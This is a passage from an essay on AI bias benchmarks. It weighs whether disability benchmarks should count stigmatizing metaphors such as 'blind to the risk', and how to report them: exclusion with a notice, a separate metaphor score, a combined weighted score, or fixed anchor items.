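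The form of the question can matter even more. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) adapted existing benchmarks to ask about groups either separately or side by side. For example, they might ask a model whether a school should hire Mary, or which of Mary and James it should hire. They measured bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. On one gender benchmark, the magnitude of Qwen2.5-32B's bias was about 0.02 when it judged the options separately and 0.74 when it had to choose between them. The two formats did not differ significantly when the text contained enough information to answer the question.

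The broadest evidence comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning ranked the models fairly consistently, but correlations between bias benchmarks were often near zero or negative. Rankings for race and gender on the same benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender on two different benchmarks. The design of a test therefore seems to affect its results more than the choice of group does.

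Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on *BBQ* correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one *BBQ* question, John and Maria both often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it fails to detect that the text doesn't contain the answer. The researchers caution that low correlations between bias benchmarks do not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together.

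These findings weaken one half of the concession by Robertson and colleagues. A disability benchmark is unlikely to be comparable with other bias benchmarks even if it leaves out metaphors, so including them would reduce comparability little. None of these studies looked specifically at whether disability benchmarks agree, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree much more than benchmarks for race and gender do.

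Within one benchmark, identical templates still allow a rough comparison between groups, and including metaphors would damage it. Benchmarks already agree poorly with each other, but that doesn't justify making their agreement worse. If two tests disagree and only one includes metaphors, researchers have one more possible explanation to rule out.

### Ways to report metaphors

The easiest option is to leave the metaphors out and say so. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and drew up a checklist for new ones. One item on it is to acknowledge any aspects of the subject that the benchmark excludes. Designers of a disability benchmark could state that its score covers sentences about disabled people but not phrases such as "blind to the risk". The score's meaning would stay fairly clear, and the designers would not have to decide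 which metaphors are harmful before anyone has good evidence.

Few people will read a notice explaining the score, and a company can publish the score in a table of results without it. Developers also tend to work on what benchmarks measure, so metaphors left out of the benchmark might get no attention for years.

A separate metaphor score would deal with most of this. The benchmark would report the literal gap as before, with a metaphor rate next to it. Nobody would need to choose a weight, and the literal comparison between blind people and Muslims would be unaffected. For "Muslim", the metaphor column should read "not applicable", because a zero would look like a good result. Bean and colleagues' checklist likewise recommends measuring the parts of a complex subject separately. In their review, 61.2 percent of the benchmarks had a subject with several parts.

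Two scores also let companies publish only the better one. *BBQ* already has an accuracy score and a bias score, and Desai and colleagues note that people usually report accuracy, even though it tracks reasoning. A metaphor score would need checking too. In the same study, benchmarks that used a language model to grade free writing tended to agree with one another whatever their subject, so a metaphor score produced this way might partly measure how well a model does on tests of that kind.

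The third option is one combined score. Its best defence is that stigma may be cumulative, as Robertson and colleagues argue, so a complete measure should add up all the ways language contributes to it. The parts of a total do not have to resemble each other. The Apgar score, an example from Desai and colleagues, combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not go together. A combined score would also stop a developer from getting a top mark while ignoring metaphors.

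A fair total score for each group would need to include the figurative language that stigmatizes that group. For Muslims, this might include phrases such as "a fatwa against carbohydrates", which a test built around the word "Muslim" would miss. Even then, researchers would have to decide how bad such a phrase is compared with a disability metaphor such as "blind to the risk", and readers could not see that decision in the score.

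A combined score can also hide a model getting worse. In the invented example, "blind" had a literal gap of −0.04, a metaphorical gap of −0.40 and a combined gap of −0.148. Suppose a new version halves the metaphorical gap to −0.20 but triples the literal one to −0.12. The combined gap is now 0.7 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × (−0.20) = −0.144. By this measure the model has improved slightly, although it treats blind people much worse. Anyone who publishes a combined score should therefore also publish its parts and the weight, and use the total only to compare models.

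The last option is to keep a fixed set of literal items as an anchor, as exam boards do when they repeat some questions in two versions of an exam to check whether one is harder. If a model's gap on the fixed items is −0.04 in both years, but its overall gap grows to −0.148 when the benchmark adds metaphors, the new items account for the whole change.

Researchers can also link the old and new versions of a benchmark by running the same models on both and seeing how the scores relate. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that every model can answer every item, which is rarely practical with human test-takers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance, across a wide range of scores and several model families.

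Anchors can put two versions of one test on a common scale, but not two different tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* makes this point about MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, and its successor MMLU-Pro, which has different questions, different answer options and harder reasoning. Literal sentences about blind accountants and metaphorical sentences about blind boards differ at least as much. An anchor can show how much of a change in score comes from the metaphors, but it cannot convert a metaphor score into an equivalent amount of literal bias.

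Choosing anchor items takes work because they must behave the same way for every group. For translated benchmarks, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, then tested whether each remaining item was unexpectedly hard or easy in a particular language. Designers of a disability benchmark could look for templates that behave consistently across groups. "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden" might qualify, while a template about driving to work would be a poor anchor for "blind".

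Different methods may disagree about which items are safe to use as anchors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) checked its choice of anchors against two older methods. All three ranked the items broadly similarly, but the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.24, and one of the older methods gave no result in about 32 percent of cases. Items can also stop working if they appear in a model's training data, so the designers should keep some private.

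Anchoring works well with a separate metaphor score. The literal items would provide the literal score and also serve as the anchor, so results would stay comparable from year to year as long as those items stayed the same. The designers could then revise the list of metaphors whenever disabled readers asked them to add or remove a phrase.
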